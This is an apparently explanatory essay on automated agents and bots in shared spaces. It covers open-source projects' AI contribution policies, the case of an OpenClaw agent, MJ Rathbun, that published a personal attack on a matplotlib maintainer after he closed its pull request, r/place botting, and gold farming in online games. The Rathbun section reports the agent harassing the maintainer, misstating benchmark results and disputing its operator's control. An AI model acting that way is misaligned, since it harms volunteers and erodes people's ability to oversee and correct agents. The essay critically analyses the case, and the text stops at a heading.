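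Of the policies, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, but projects disagree about what they should disclose and where. The maintainers of Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, reject pull requests if they suspect that a contributor has hidden the use of AI. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library, want contributors to remove the lines that credit an AI tool as co-author and to take responsibility for every line they submit. A tool that adds this credit by default will therefore follow some projects' rules and break others'.

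More policies forbid AI in comments, discussions or similar communication (27.8%) than forbid AI-written code (14.9%). This makes sense if reviewers ask questions partly to check whether the contributor understands the change, because an agent's answers wouldn't show that.

The survey also counted 188 measures against low-quality AI work. Almost half (91) let maintainers close pull requests with little or no review, and 39 let them ban or block people. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, asks contributors to open no more than three requests at a time, the same limit as DataFusion's. Vitest, a testing tool, puts a "maybe automated" label on requests that look automated and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

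Only 26 of the measures explicitly bar fully autonomous agents, but 189 policies require human involvement, so Hora and colleagues' description of such agents as largely forbidden seems fair. An agent that submits work no person has read would break most of those 189 policies, whether or not they mention agents. Only three policies accept full automation. A few projects are enthusiastic about AI contributions. Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, calls AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and gives agents instructions for handling review comments.

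These rules are very new. In a wider sample of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, only eight dated from 2025, and maintainers had already revised about half. Some projects revised their rules to tell agents to stay away, while NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for agents instead.

How well the policies work is less clear. Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require, not whether contributors comply. They cite a separate study in which Chen and colleagues examined 385 policies and found that adopting one was associated with more disclosure and richer discussion during review.

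### A ban, a condition and a message to agents

| | Zig | rust-analyzer | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the project makes | A programming language | A tool that helps people write code in the Rust language | A program for running language models |
| Its rule | No content from language models | AI is allowed if a person understands the result | Agents without human oversight must not contribute |
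| Whom the rule addresses | Contributors | Contributors | The agents themselves |

Zig bans all text from language models, "whether it be code or prose", so its developers can't be objecting only to faulty code. Reviewers don't have to decide how much AI help is too much, but they may still be unable to tell who has used it. The ban also excludes careful contributors who would have checked everything the AI wrote. PocketBase, a database program, went further and temporarily accepted pull requests only from existing collaborators, citing "recent LLM spam". This also shut out strangers who had never used AI.

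The rust-analyzer maintainers explain in their policy that other software depends on the project's "foundational" work, so they require a person who understands what the AI produced. They also forbid autonomous agents from opening pull requests or reporting issues. Reviewers can test a person's understanding by asking questions, which is easier than proving where the code came from, but this takes some of the time the rule is meant to save.

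The llama.cpp maintainers wrote part of their contributors' guide for agents to read. They tell any agent "operating without human oversight" to stop, and to update its memory or settings so that it no longer treats llama.cpp as a target. They evidently object to the lack of supervision rather than to AI itself, since their project exists to run language models. Addressing agents directly is sensible because an unsupervised agent may be the only one that reads the rules. The instruction about memory could also prevent repeated attempts by the same agent, if the agent reads the guide and obeys it. Researchers have begun to test whether agents do this.

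DSPy, a toolkit for building programs on language models, also bars autonomous agents, but it tells them to have their users submit the contributions instead. This puts a person between the agent and the maintainers, though it doesn't save the maintainers any time if the user forwards the work without reading it.

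## How should an agent respond when its work is refused?

A rule against unsupervised agents doesn't settle what an agent should do after a maintainer applies it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent responded by publishing an attack on him. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that gets about 130 million downloads a month.

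The agent argued that maintainers should judge code and not its author. That is a good argument when deciding whether a bug is real, but a poor one when deciding who may take part in a project. Even if the agent had been right, it had better ways to object than attacking Shambaugh.

### From a closed request to a locked thread

Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib might run slightly faster if it used a different function to combine arrays of numbers. He wrote this up as a "good first issue", a small task for people new to the project. He says that describing the change and measuring its effect took longer than making the change would have.

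On 10 February the agent, which, like TomWikiAssist, ran on OpenClaw, opened a pull request for the task. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that its first version had mechanically replaced the old function in 52 places across 20 files. The project's automated tests failed almost immediately. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

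According to Malik's *When AI Fights Back*, Shambaugh closed the request about 40 minutes after it opened. He explained that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the closure as routine.

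The agent then commented on the closed request with a link to a blog post about him. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." DeepakNess, in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, puts the comment about 30 minutes after the closure, while Malik puts it five hours after, at 05:23 UTC on 11 February. The agent deleted its first comment and reposted it because the link was wrong, which may explain the difference.

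In its post of about 1,100 words, the agent accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting a "little fiefdom", and called him a hypocrite because matplotlib had merged similar speed improvements of his own. Shambaugh says the post presented invented details as fact and used personal information the agent had found online. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent called all this a "counterattack" and listed "research is weaponizable" among its lessons.

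The agent later apologized. Malik dates the apology to the same day as the attack, and Mossdorf, in *WTF*, dates it to the day after. The agent wrote that it had crossed a line, and promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its replies focused on the work. It left the original attack online. By 12 February the closed request had 45 comments, some from developers trying to manipulate the agent with their own instructions, and the maintainer Thomas Caswell restricted the thread to the project's collaborators.

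### How far a person steered the agent

The operator came forward six days after the attack, still anonymously, and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. When the agent passed on the criticism afterward, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

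The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right or let anyone bully it. Its one general rule was against being nasty and leaking private information, and everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared or changed. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was, since it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

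Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into this stretch. The research and long posts also came faster than a person could have produced them by hand.

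This is good evidence that software did the work, but weaker evidence that nobody told it what to do, because an operator can send an instruction in seconds. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could also easily prompt it while staying in full control. Outsiders can see only GitHub's public records, and the rest of the account comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. Malik therefore overstates the evidence by saying flatly that no human told the agent to do it.

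The operator is responsible whether or not they ordered the attack. Giving an agent a public blog and telling it to stop asking questions removed the step at which a person could have prevented the attack. The operator also kept the agent running for six days afterwards without explaining why.

### Should maintainers judge only the code?

Insults aside, the agent argued that users benefit from faster software no matter who wrote it, so a maintainer who refuses a sound change because of its author makes users worse off for no reason. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post.

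The agent was misleading, though, when it complained that matplotlib had accepted Shambaugh's 25% speed-up but refused the agent's 36% one. The text of the pull request, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, shows that the 36% figure came from the benchmarks in the issue, which Shambaugh had run himself. It was also the better of two results; the other was 24%.

The request would still have been refused if the maintainers had judged the code alone. Malik reports that the maintainer Tim Hoffmann found a clear gain only for arrays of more than about 3,000 elements, and that another contributor got different results on different machines. The maintainers decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making. Several people spent time establishing this, and the agent did not account for that time in its argument.

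A more basic problem is that the issue existed to train people. The compiler project LLVM keeps AI tools away from such tasks for the same reason. Larson (2026), in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, notes that maintainers leave these tasks undone on purpose. An agent that completes one takes away the exercise and gives the project a small patch that its maintainers could easily have written.

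Maintainers teach newcomers partly in the hope that some will stay and help run the project. The agent might have replied that it was a newcomer too, since it planned to look for more good first issues "to build experience" and kept notes between sessions, so it could in principle have improved. But its operator could end its involvement at any time, and the agent's GitHub account had gone inactive by the time Shambaugh wrote about the operator's statement. This objection applies only to work set aside for learners, so it isn't a reason to refuse an agent's fix for an ordinary bug.

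For ordinary bugs, the time reviewing takes matters more, and Hoffmann raised it on the pull request. Checking nine replaced lines wouldn't have taken long, so this is a weak reason for refusing that one request, but a much better reason for having a general rule. The rule only saves time if maintainers can refuse an agent's work without examining it first.

Finally, somebody has to answer for a change after it enters the project. If a patch causes a fault six months later, maintainers want to ask its author what the code was meant to do. Matplotlib's maintainers could not have asked this operator, because nobody could identify the operator when the request arrived. Human contributors also disappear or use pseudonyms, so agents differ from them here only in degree. DrBacchus, a blog about open source, argues that nobody can contribute meaningfully without talking to the other participants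 and building trust. That seems too strong for a corrected typo but reasonable for code that others must maintain.

The agent later disputed that its operator was responsible, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can only add a line to an agent's instructions. This is wrong, because an operator can also switch the agent off, take away its passwords or insist on approving its posts. If operators had so little control, that would be a reason to keep such agents out, since nobody could correct them.

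The argument for judging the code is much stronger when an agent finds a security flaw. Whether an attacker can exploit the flaw doesn't depend on who reported it, and users bear the risk if maintainers ignore a correct report. For this reason, curl's maintainers refused to dismiss AI-assisted reports. Maintainers should take the report seriously, but they can confirm the flaw and write their own fix without merging the agent's patch or accepting the agent as a contributor.

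### What the agent should have done

The agent should have accepted the closure and stopped work on the request. Maintainers don't owe every contributor a technical explanation, and many refused requests from agents never get one. An agent shouldn't treat silence, or a reason it finds unconvincing, as permission to continue. It can record the refusal and the project's rule in its notes so that it doesn't send similar work again. Its operator loses little, because open-source licences let people keep their own modified copy of the software.

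An agent with something to appeal should use the channel that the community provides. In a reply on the closed request, written mostly for future agents, Shambaugh said that a suitable first step would have been a comment asking for an explanation. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* also offers a chat room and community meetings. The agent considered appealing to the other maintainers only as a later step, "if the gatekeeping continues", after it had already published the attack.

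An agent also shouldn't resend the refused change from another account or have a second agent send it. Nobody has accused MJ Rathbun of this, but the agents on DseWiki did something similar when they backed up pages the moderator was deleting. Each new attempt forces a reviewer to make the same decision again. An agent doesn't get tired of trying, so the reviewer may eventually give in or let one through by mistake. The agent can send a corrected version if the maintainers have asked for one.

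The clearest rule is that an agent should leave the person who refused its work alone. People criticise maintainers in public, sometimes fairly, and banning all criticism would protect bad decisions. But a person usually spends an evening writing a critical post and risks their own reputation, while an agent can research and attack everyone who refuses its work, at almost no risk to an anonymous operator. Even accurate attacks would be unacceptable, because hostile profiles of every reviewer would discourage people from reviewing.

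Shambaugh also spent hours that day writing a response to the attack, even though he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked. Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that it had to withdraw because an AI tool had made up quotations from him. An apology can't undo this, but the agent could at least have put a correction at the top of its original post. Deleting everything would have been less helpful, because Shambaugh wanted the account preserved as a public record.

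All this is easier if the agent refers a refusal to its operator and waits. MJ Rathbun did tell its operator about comments, but the operator wasn't willing to deal with them. The general instruction not to be nasty evidently wasn't enough either. An operator could instead set up the software so that the agent can't publish anything about a named person until somebody has read it. Larson wants the companies behind AI platforms to build better safeguards, but that would only partly help here, because the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

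### Should an agent ever contest a decision?

There should be some way to contest a refusal, because maintainers make mistakes. They may misread a test result, close a real security fix as spam, or mistake a person's careful work for a machine's. The agent may be the only one that has noticed the error, and if nobody is allowed to object, users have to live with it.

Letting agents file their own appeals would again take up too much of the maintainers' time. If a project refused 20 requests from agents in a week, every agent appealed, and each appeal took 15 minutes to answer, the maintainers would spend five hours that week explaining decisions they had already made. The agents would have no reason to appeal only their strongest cases, since filing an appeal takes them almost no effort.

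An operator who has to write the appeal must take the time to read the refusal and decide whether the maintainers have missed something. The operator also risks their reputation by defending the change under a name the maintainers can hold to account. This should filter out most weak appeals. Some operators will paste in whatever the agent drafts, but maintainers can test for that by asking a question about the code. One appeal with new information seems enough, and the maintainers' answer to it should stand.

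Where a project accepts agents, the agent can still answer a reviewer's question itself, ask once what a refusal meant, or report a dangerous flaw privately through the project's security channel. It can report the flaw even if the maintainers have refused its patch, because it is then passing on information rather than demanding a merge. It should not campaign for different rules. Shambaugh's reply asked agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy, which they were still discussing among themselves and with other people in open source. Operators who think the policy is wrong can join that discussion themselves.

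An appeal would probably have failed in this case because the issue was for human newcomers, the policy required a person who understood the code, and the speed gain turned out to be unreliable. The operator could have asked to do the task personally and learn how the two functions differ, which was Shambaugh's purpose in writing the issue.

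## What did the r/place canvas show about bots under a time limit?

On r/place, Reddit's shared canvas, every change appeared immediately and anyone who disliked it had to paint over it, whereas Matplotlib's maintainers could refuse MJ Rathbun's change before it reached any users. The main restraint on r/place players was the cooldown between pixels, which limited how fast each account could paint but did little to limit a person who controlled many accounts.

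### Twelve pixels an hour

Reddit opened the canvas for three days in April 2017, about three and a half in April 2022 and about five in July 2023. The basic rules stayed the same. *Latent Structure in Collaboration* (2018) reports that the wait between placing pixels varied from 5 to 20 minutes in 2017. In 2022 it was about five minutes. Reddit enlarged the canvas from 1 million pixels to 4 million during the 2022 edition and to 6 million during the 2023 edition, but players still fought over space. *No Place for Old Memes* (Wu and Silva, 2024) studied all three editions and found that less than 7% of changes survived to the end.

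With a five-minute wait, an account can place 12 pixels an hour. Repainting a 10,000-pixel image every hour takes about 834 accounts (10,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 833.3), but defenders seldom have to repaint everything. If attackers spoil 5% of the image in an hour, 42 accounts can repair it if they don't duplicate each other's work. Attackers have the same wait, and spoiling or restoring a pixel takes one placement, so the side with more active accounts has a large advantage.

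People also have to sleep. In 2022, players from Singapore drew their flag on an area of 37 by 24 pixels, or 888 pixels. Their planning server had 38 members, who could have placed at most 456 pixels an hour if all were awake and clicking. In *Digitized Love, Pixelated War, and the Joy of Discovery in r/Place*, Carrico (2022) reports that they formed nine alliances with groups in other time zones and that the allies protected each other's territory overnight.

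A bot can keep placing pixels overnight. Someone who plays for four hours in an evening can place 48 pixels, while a bot on one account can place 288 in a day. Using more accounts widens the gap. David (2023), in *Retrospective of r/place 2023*, describes having 60 accounts left over from the previous year. At 12 pixels each, those accounts could place 720 pixels an hour, more than all 38 members of the Singapore server, without any account breaking the cooldown. An operator with 60 AI agents, each using its own account, would have the same advantage.

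### What the bot figures measure

Wu and Silva looked for likely bots by finding accounts that changed pixels more often than once every five minutes on average. These accounts made 0.3% of the changes in 2017 and 17.1% in 2023, when there were 161,640 of them.

| | 2017 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that the study counted | 16,559,897 | 149,560,838 | 122,719,796 |
| Changes by accounts faster than the five-minute limit | 51,953 (0.3%) | 274,579 (0.18%) | 20,938,176 (17.1%) |
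| Accounts that the study counted | 1,166,925 | 108,034,224 | 78,582,675 |
| Average changes per account | 14.19 | 1.38 | 1.56 |

Wu and Silva report 0.002% for 2022, but their counts give 0.18%. They probably forgot to multiply the fraction, 0.0018, by 100. The fast accounts' share of all accounts that year has the same problem and should be about 0.0013%. 2023 still stands out after both corrections.

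The account totals are more doubtful. Mediaweek's *10.4 million people get involved as r/place returns to Reddit* gives Reddit's own figures for 2022 as over 10.4 million users and over 160 million tiles. The study's count of changes is close to Reddit's, especially since it leaves out the final hours, when players could place only white. But it counts ten times as many accounts. With 10.4 million accounts, the average would be about 14 changes each, almost the same as in 2017, so Reddit's total is more believable. The study may have counted many accounts more than once.

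The 2023 total probably has the same fault, because it also implies fewer than two changes per account. There seems to be no official figure to check it against. Gülen (2023) wrote in *Reddit pixel battle draws to an end*, the day before the event closed, that there was no hard data on how many people had taken part. If players in 2023 also averaged 14 changes, there were about 9 million accounts, and the fast ones made up nearly 2% of them instead of the study's 0.21%.

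The 17.1% figure doesn't depend on the number of accounts, but its interpretation depends on the length of the cooldown. Place Wiki's *r/place 2023* (2023) gives five minutes, as Wu and Silva do, while Know Your Meme (2023) gives two. The busiest account made 3,904 changes in 125 hours, or one every 1.9 minutes. A five-minute cooldown should have limited it to about 1,500. Its pace is much closer to the two-minute limit, though still slightly too fast. If Reddit did shorten the cooldown, many of the accounts the study flagged may have stayed within the limit, and some may have belonged to very dedicated people.

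The filter also misses every bot that obeys the cooldown. It would flag one account that placed 15 pixels an hour but none of 60 accounts that each placed 12. Wu and Silva mention that players in 2017 shared bots that drew a chosen image automatically, so the true share of automated changes that year could be well above 0.3%. They still cite the 0.3% in describing the 2017 event as predominantly human. That description may be right, but a count of unusually fast accounts can't establish it. Nobody knows how much of the canvas was painted by bots in any of the three editions.

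### Few hands and large groups

Wu and Silva found that, even with the cooldown, a relatively small share of accounts did much of the work in all three editions. The busiest account in 2017 made 545 changes, about 38 times the average. A cooldown prevents anyone from placing a thousand pixels in an hour, but someone who comes back every few minutes for three days will still place far more than someone who places a few and leaves.

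Players also became more concentrated in large groups during the 2017 event. Wu and Silva found this by reconstructing which players had worked together by 24, 48 and 72 hours, including on images that others later painted over. They suggest that large groups were better able to keep an image repaired when each member could act only once every five minutes.

The typical member also did less in a large group than in a small one, and more of a large group's changes were wasted on pixels that already had the right colour. The link between size and waste weakened from 2017 to 2023. Bots may have helped, because a program can check a pixel before painting it, but groups also got better at planning and sharing templates, which are images showing the right colour for each pixel.

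But size didn't guarantee success. Wu and Silva trained a model to predict which 2017 images would survive, using group size, image area, start time and variety of colours. The model's predictions were only slightly better than chance for the first 48 hours, and improved once borders had settled. One group set out to fill a corner with blue and did a lot of work early on, but lost much of its territory before the end. So there is stronger evidence that players gathered in large groups than that large groups won because of their size.

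### A logo that an ally's bots protected

In 2022 about 160 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, tried to put its logo on the canvas. Their early attempts failed. They negotiated with neighbouring groups and sometimes reached agreements with several at once, but they twice lost their place because they hadn't agreed terms with every group. They finally succeeded in a blank area that Reddit had just added, where they could negotiate before the space filled up.

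The effective altruists' strongest ally was the neighboring group, fans of the cartoon *My Little Pony*. The fans included the logo in their own template, so many of their members and a fair number of their bots defended it along with their own artwork. The effective altruists benefited from these bots but ran none on that spot themselves.

Afterwards the organisers concluded that holding an area of any worthwhile size would take either an unsustainable number of people or many bots. But they found that much of the fun and team spirit came when no bots were involved. If they tried again, they would use bots only to maintain a large logo and web address, and let people draw smaller logos and phrases by hand.

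That compromise seems sensible for the group, since it would automate the dull repairs and keep the enjoyable part for people. It is less attractive to the neighbours, because a large logo that bots maintain all night takes up space that other people might have won by hand.

### Cheating, defence or part of the game?

Reddit's 2017 instructions told players that after placing a tile, "you must wait to place another". A bot that waits follows this instruction, but players disagreed about whether that was enough to make a bot acceptable.

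Some people thought botting was cheating. Users of pxls.space, a canvas site modelled on r/place, wrote "botting is a sin!!" on Reddit's 2022 canvas, according to Pxls Wiki's *Pxls.space on r/place 2*. Before the 2023 edition, David's main group banned bots and alternate accounts. He was slightly surprised but not angry, and at first planned to follow the rules and place a few pixels by hand.

David then joined a smaller group that used bots and eventually split off with its own template. Its members treated bots as ordinary tools. Some adjusted the template to make the best use of the available accounts, and others negotiated with the neighbours. Towards the end, Reddit's anti-bot measures began to catch more of their accounts, so David switched to a browser-based program that should have been harder to detect. The group's artwork survived.

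Defending an image is a fairly strong argument for running a bot on a single account. If rivals attack at four in the morning, the image's creators can ask friends in another time zone for help or leave a program running, and either way each account places no more than 12 pixels an hour. But defence doesn't justify evading detection or using 60 accounts, which gives one person as much influence over the canvas as 60 others. Once David's group was evading detection, it was working against the people who ran the canvas as well as its rivals.

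Once one group uses defensive bots to automate its repairs, its neighbours may have to do the same, find an ally with bots or risk losing their space. If they all automate, nobody gains much over the others, but anyone still placing pixels by hand is worse off.

It's reasonable to call bots "part of the game" if all the players have agreed to them, and a contest between bots could be fun to program. But most people on r/place had come to place pixels themselves and couldn't know whether they were competing against a person. A bot on the canvas does what people came to do, unlike ClueBot NG, which takes a tedious job away from Wikipedia's volunteers.

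### What other canvases decided

The first pxls.space canvas opened shortly after r/place closed in 2017. Pxls Wiki's *Canvas 2* describes how the second, which opened on 9 April that year, added automated tools against bots and manual tools against people with several accounts. Timing alone was poor evidence of bots because, in a large group, small differences between internet connections spread out the placements. This made simple bots hard to distinguish from many people clicking at about the same time.

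Players on pxls.space also disagreed about bots. One player, Sorunome, led a group called the Foxes and developed a bot that placed pixels for its members and detected damage to their art. Sorunome later led the pxls.space project for more than a year.

Enforcement did have some effect. On a later canvas, raiders from another site tried to cover everything in red, starting with the Canadian flag, but gave up after staff banned them for using bots and multiple accounts, according to Pxls Wiki's *List of notable wars*. Staff can also remove a banned user's pixels, according to the wiki's *Pxls staff* page. A ban alone would leave the damage for others to repair at whatever rate the limit allows, such as 12 pixels an hour. David complained that Reddit seemed unable to restore even one damaged area in 2023, after bots on new accounts had covered large parts of the canvas.

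The site's users also have customs about restraint. Pxls Wiki's *Unspoken rules* advises people to claim only as much space as they can fill in a reasonable time, usually a couple of weeks, and to leave at least one pixel around other people's art. It calls AI-generated art controversial and "probably best to avoid". The advice about space works only when people place pixels at roughly human speed, since a group with enough bots could fill almost any area in two weeks.

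After r/place ended in 2023, users of Lemmy, a decentralised alternative to Reddit, held a canvas event using the same software as pxls.space. As far as David could tell, nobody used bots. David thought the result was very good and found it far more peaceful to take part, though just as time-consuming. The absence of bots may have helped, but so may the different community and lower stakes.

Wplace, which opened in July 2025, lets people draw on a map of the world. ClickOrlando's *Welcome to wplace* (2025) puts its size at more than 4 trillion pixels. Players start with 30 pixels and regain one every 30 seconds. At 120 pixels an hour, repainting a 10,000-pixel image every hour would need 84 accounts, a tenth of the number that r/place required. The map has plenty of space, but players still compete for famous places.

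Wplace's *Community Guidelines*, in a copy last updated in April 2026, allow players to fight over territory and paint over each other's work. Players are temporarily suspended for griefing (wrecking someone's art only to harass or frustrate them) and permanently banned for using bots or more than one account. The *Community Guidelines* of Dynastic, another r/place imitator, welcome some griefing because it makes room for new art, but limit each player to one account for fairness.

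It makes sense to punish automation more severely than vandalism because a vandal working by hand spends about as much time destroying an image as its defenders spend repairing it, while someone with a bot spends almost none. A cooldown limits how much each account can do. Combined with the one-account rule, it limits how much each person can do, as long as the site can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

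## What do bots do to the economy of an online game?

In many online games, how much players can gather depends mostly on how long they play, unlike on r/place, where the cooldown gave every account the same allowance of pixels. A bot that never logs off can therefore collect far more than a person. Its coins add to the money in the game, which tends to push prices up, but the goods it gathers become cheaper because there are more of them.

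Researchers have measured how much money gold farmers move and how they react to bans. They have seldom measured how gold farming affects prices, although researchers and game companies often say that bots cause inflation.

### How money enters and leaves

In World of Warcraft, a fantasy game made by Blizzard Entertainment, players get gold by killing monsters and completing quests. The game creates this gold, so no other player loses any. When one player buys a sword from another, the gold only changes hands. Gold leaves the game when players pay the game itself, for instance to repair their armour or to travel. Designers call these payments sinks.

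If more gold enters the game than leaves it, players have more to spend on roughly the same goods, so they bid up prices. For example, 1,000 players who each earn 100 gold an hour and play for two hours a day create 200,000 gold a day. Adding 50 bots that earn at the same rate around the clock increases the number of accounts by only 5%, but it creates another 120,000 gold a day, a 60% increase.

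The total amount of gold in the game can grow even faster. If players pay 180,000 gold a day into sinks, the total rises by 20,000 a day without bots and by 140,000, or seven times as fast, with bots that pay nothing into sinks. Real bots do pay for some repairs, and people who buy the bots' gold may spend part of it in sinks, so the true effect would be smaller.

Bots lower the price of the goods they gather. Edward Castronova, an economist at Indiana University, explained this in an expert report for Blizzard, excerpted in Virtually Blind (2008), a blog about the law of virtual worlds. In his example, a casual player comes home from a quest with 6 gold and one Essence of Water, an armour ingredient that the designers expect the player to sell for another 6. If bots flood the market and the price falls to 2, the same trip earns 8 gold instead of 12. A horse still costs 120 gold because the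 designers have fixed its price, so the player needs 15 trips to buy one instead of 10.

Players who make armour gain from cheap ingredients, and so do their customers if the armour gets cheaper too. The bots' owners gain, as do players who would rather buy gold than earn it. People who gather by hand are worse off, and they probably include many newcomers with little else to sell. They also pay more for anything bots can't gather, because other players have more gold to bid with.

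### What researchers have measured

In early work, Castronova used the prices people paid for items from the game EverQuest, on eBay and elsewhere, to estimate that an hour of play was worth $3.42, as Quiggin (2005) recounts in *The Everquest Economy*. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Real-Money Trade in the Products of Synthetic Economies* (Castronova, 2006) then used a supply-and-demand model to analyse the trade in game goods for real money. It treats the damage to other people's play as an externality, an effect on people outside the deal. That is a sensible way to think about gold farming, but we can't learn from a model how large the damage is.

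The most detailed measurements of gold farmers come from Aion, a fantasy game by the South Korean company NCSoft. *Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2016) uses three months of trading records from one of the game's 17 servers, starting in April 2010. The researchers looked for characters that kept giving money away. Ordinary players give presents to a few friends, but members of a gold-farming group pass their earnings upwards. Farmers collect coins and goods, merchants sell the goods, and bankers hold the money and sell it to players for real currency.

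Characters connected by such gifts made up 9.7% of the trading network but accounted for 62.2% of the money traded. Their share of the money created in Aion could be different, because the researchers left out sales through shops and agents, and a coin that goes from a farmer to a banker to a buyer presumably counts twice.

Kwon and colleagues identified 49 groups of 6 to 590 characters. They estimated that even the smallest had more than $12,000 worth of game assets in a month. That would make at least $588,000 for all 49, which is hard to reconcile with the $100,593 they give as the value of all the trades in the network. The percentages are more reliable than the dollar amounts because they don't depend on an exchange rate.

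*Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) tracked the prices of about 4,000 items in Old School RuneScape, a fantasy game published by Jagex, from August 2021 to August 2022. In December 2021, Jagex introduced a 1% tax on most sales in the game's central market and used the proceeds to buy and delete expensive items. Prices rose by about 7% for the first 34 items and 14% for the next 27, compared with similar items that Jagex did not buy. So a change in demand can move prices in a game much as economists would expect.

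The tax had little effect on how much people traded. It also removed less money from the game than it raised, because Jagex used the proceeds to buy items from players.

### Do bots cause inflation?

The extra money that bots bring into a game should raise prices if nothing else changes. But new players also arrive, designers add better equipment, and experienced players earn more per hour.

Kwon and colleagues state that gold farmers' money causes inflation but give no prices. In his report for Blizzard, Castronova explains how bots would distort prices but doesn't show that they had. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues report that Castronova and others found high inflation in EverQuest 2, but that finding alone doesn't establish the cause.

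Bots did not produce steady inflation in Old School RuneScape during the period that Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues studied, although websites sold farmed gold throughout. Average prices rose in late 2021, fell by about 10 percentage points in early 2022 and then changed little. Bots may still have made prices higher than they would otherwise have been.

Companies could test the claim with data they already have. NCSoft ran 17 Aion servers, so it could have removed gold farmers from some a few months earlier than from others and compared prices. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

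Blizzard's estimates of its own losses also need care. It reported spending $970,000 a year on catching bots and answering complaints about them, which it was well placed to know. It also claimed that Glider, a bot program, had cost it about $10.5 million in subscriptions. Castronova had calculated that a casual player needs eight months to reach the highest level, while a bot needs 20 days, so each Glider user would skip seven monthly payments of $15, or $105. Glider's maker had sold over 100,000 copies, which gives $10.5 million. The estimate assumes that people stop paying once they reach the highest level, but some players commenting on Virtually Blind said that was when the game became fun.

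### Catching bots without banning people

A bot makes money by repeating whatever pays best, so its behaviour varies less than a person's. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *You Are a Game Bot!*, used this to find bots in the NCSoft games Aion, Lineage and Blade & Soul. They divided each character's week into five-minute intervals and counted its actions of each kind, such as fighting or trading. From these counts they calculated one number per interval, which is higher when the actions are spread more evenly across the kinds.

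A bot's numbers vary much less than a person's. The researchers defined self-similarity as H = 1 − σ/2, where σ is the standard deviation of those numbers. A bot with a σ of 0.02 would score 0.99, and a person with a σ of 0.3 would score 0.85. A statistical model then combined this score with other clues, such as playing time and level.

To check the model, NCSoft's staff secretly watched characters in the game and judged which were bots. Given a random bot and a random person from this sample, the model would score the bot higher 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the game. The sample included only characters that all the observers agreed on, so the model probably does worse on doubtful cases. NCSoft used the system to block more than 15,000 bot users.

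Even a good detector can ban many innocent people, because people usually outnumber bots. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. Among the 1,000 players and 50 bots in the earlier example, it would flag 45 bots and 10 people, so nearly one in five bans would be a mistake. *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of network traffic in the game Ragnarok Online, found the same trade-off that ClueBot NG's developers faced on Wikipedia. Its cautious method flagged no human players in the study's data, while a more aggressive one caught more bots.

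Lee and colleagues suggest reducing mistakes by banning only suspects who share an internet address with other bots or have a poor payment history. The address check seems fair, though people in the same internet café might also share an address. The payment check mainly protects good customers. On Aion, at least three staff members had to agree before a ban, and players could appeal. Kwon and colleagues counted banned players who didn't appeal as confirmed bots, but some innocent people may have given up.

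Companies often delay bans and then remove many accounts at once, because a developer whose bot is banned immediately can work out which behaviour gave it away. But the bots keep earning gold during the delay. Over 30 days, the 50 bots in the example would create 3.6 million gold, and their owners could sell most of it before the company confiscated any.

NCSoft carried out ten rounds of bans during the 12 weeks that Kwon and colleagues observed. It usually banned more than 2,000 of the groups' characters in a week, while the groups created only about 100 new ones. The groups soon recovered anyway, so the researchers concluded that they had registered spare accounts in advance or stolen other people's. Kwon and colleagues recommend banning the bankers, who were only 76 of the 3,818 characters they classified. Replacing a farmer costs a group very little, but when a group loses a banker, it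 loses the money that many farmers have collected.

Publishers have also tried to discourage buyers. *'Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk'* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026) reports that Blizzard is monitoring people who buy gold in World of Warcraft: Forever and may ban them permanently. The same month, NCSoft restricted AION 2 accounts for botting, gold farming and trading for real money, according to GamerHeadlines' *AION 2 Account Restrictions For Botting And RMT* (2026). Threatening buyers makes sense because a character they have spent years developing is harder to replace than a farmer's bot.

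Game companies don't always want every bot gone. Kwon and colleagues point out that bots can look like good customers because they log in every day and, in many games, pay a monthly fee. In June 2026, World of Warcraft players were fighting a wave of bots themselves, and PC Games' *WoW* (2026) reports that this forced the bots' operators to buy boosts for their characters. The boosts raised the operators' costs, but Blizzard, the game's developer, also sells boosts.

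### Selling gold officially

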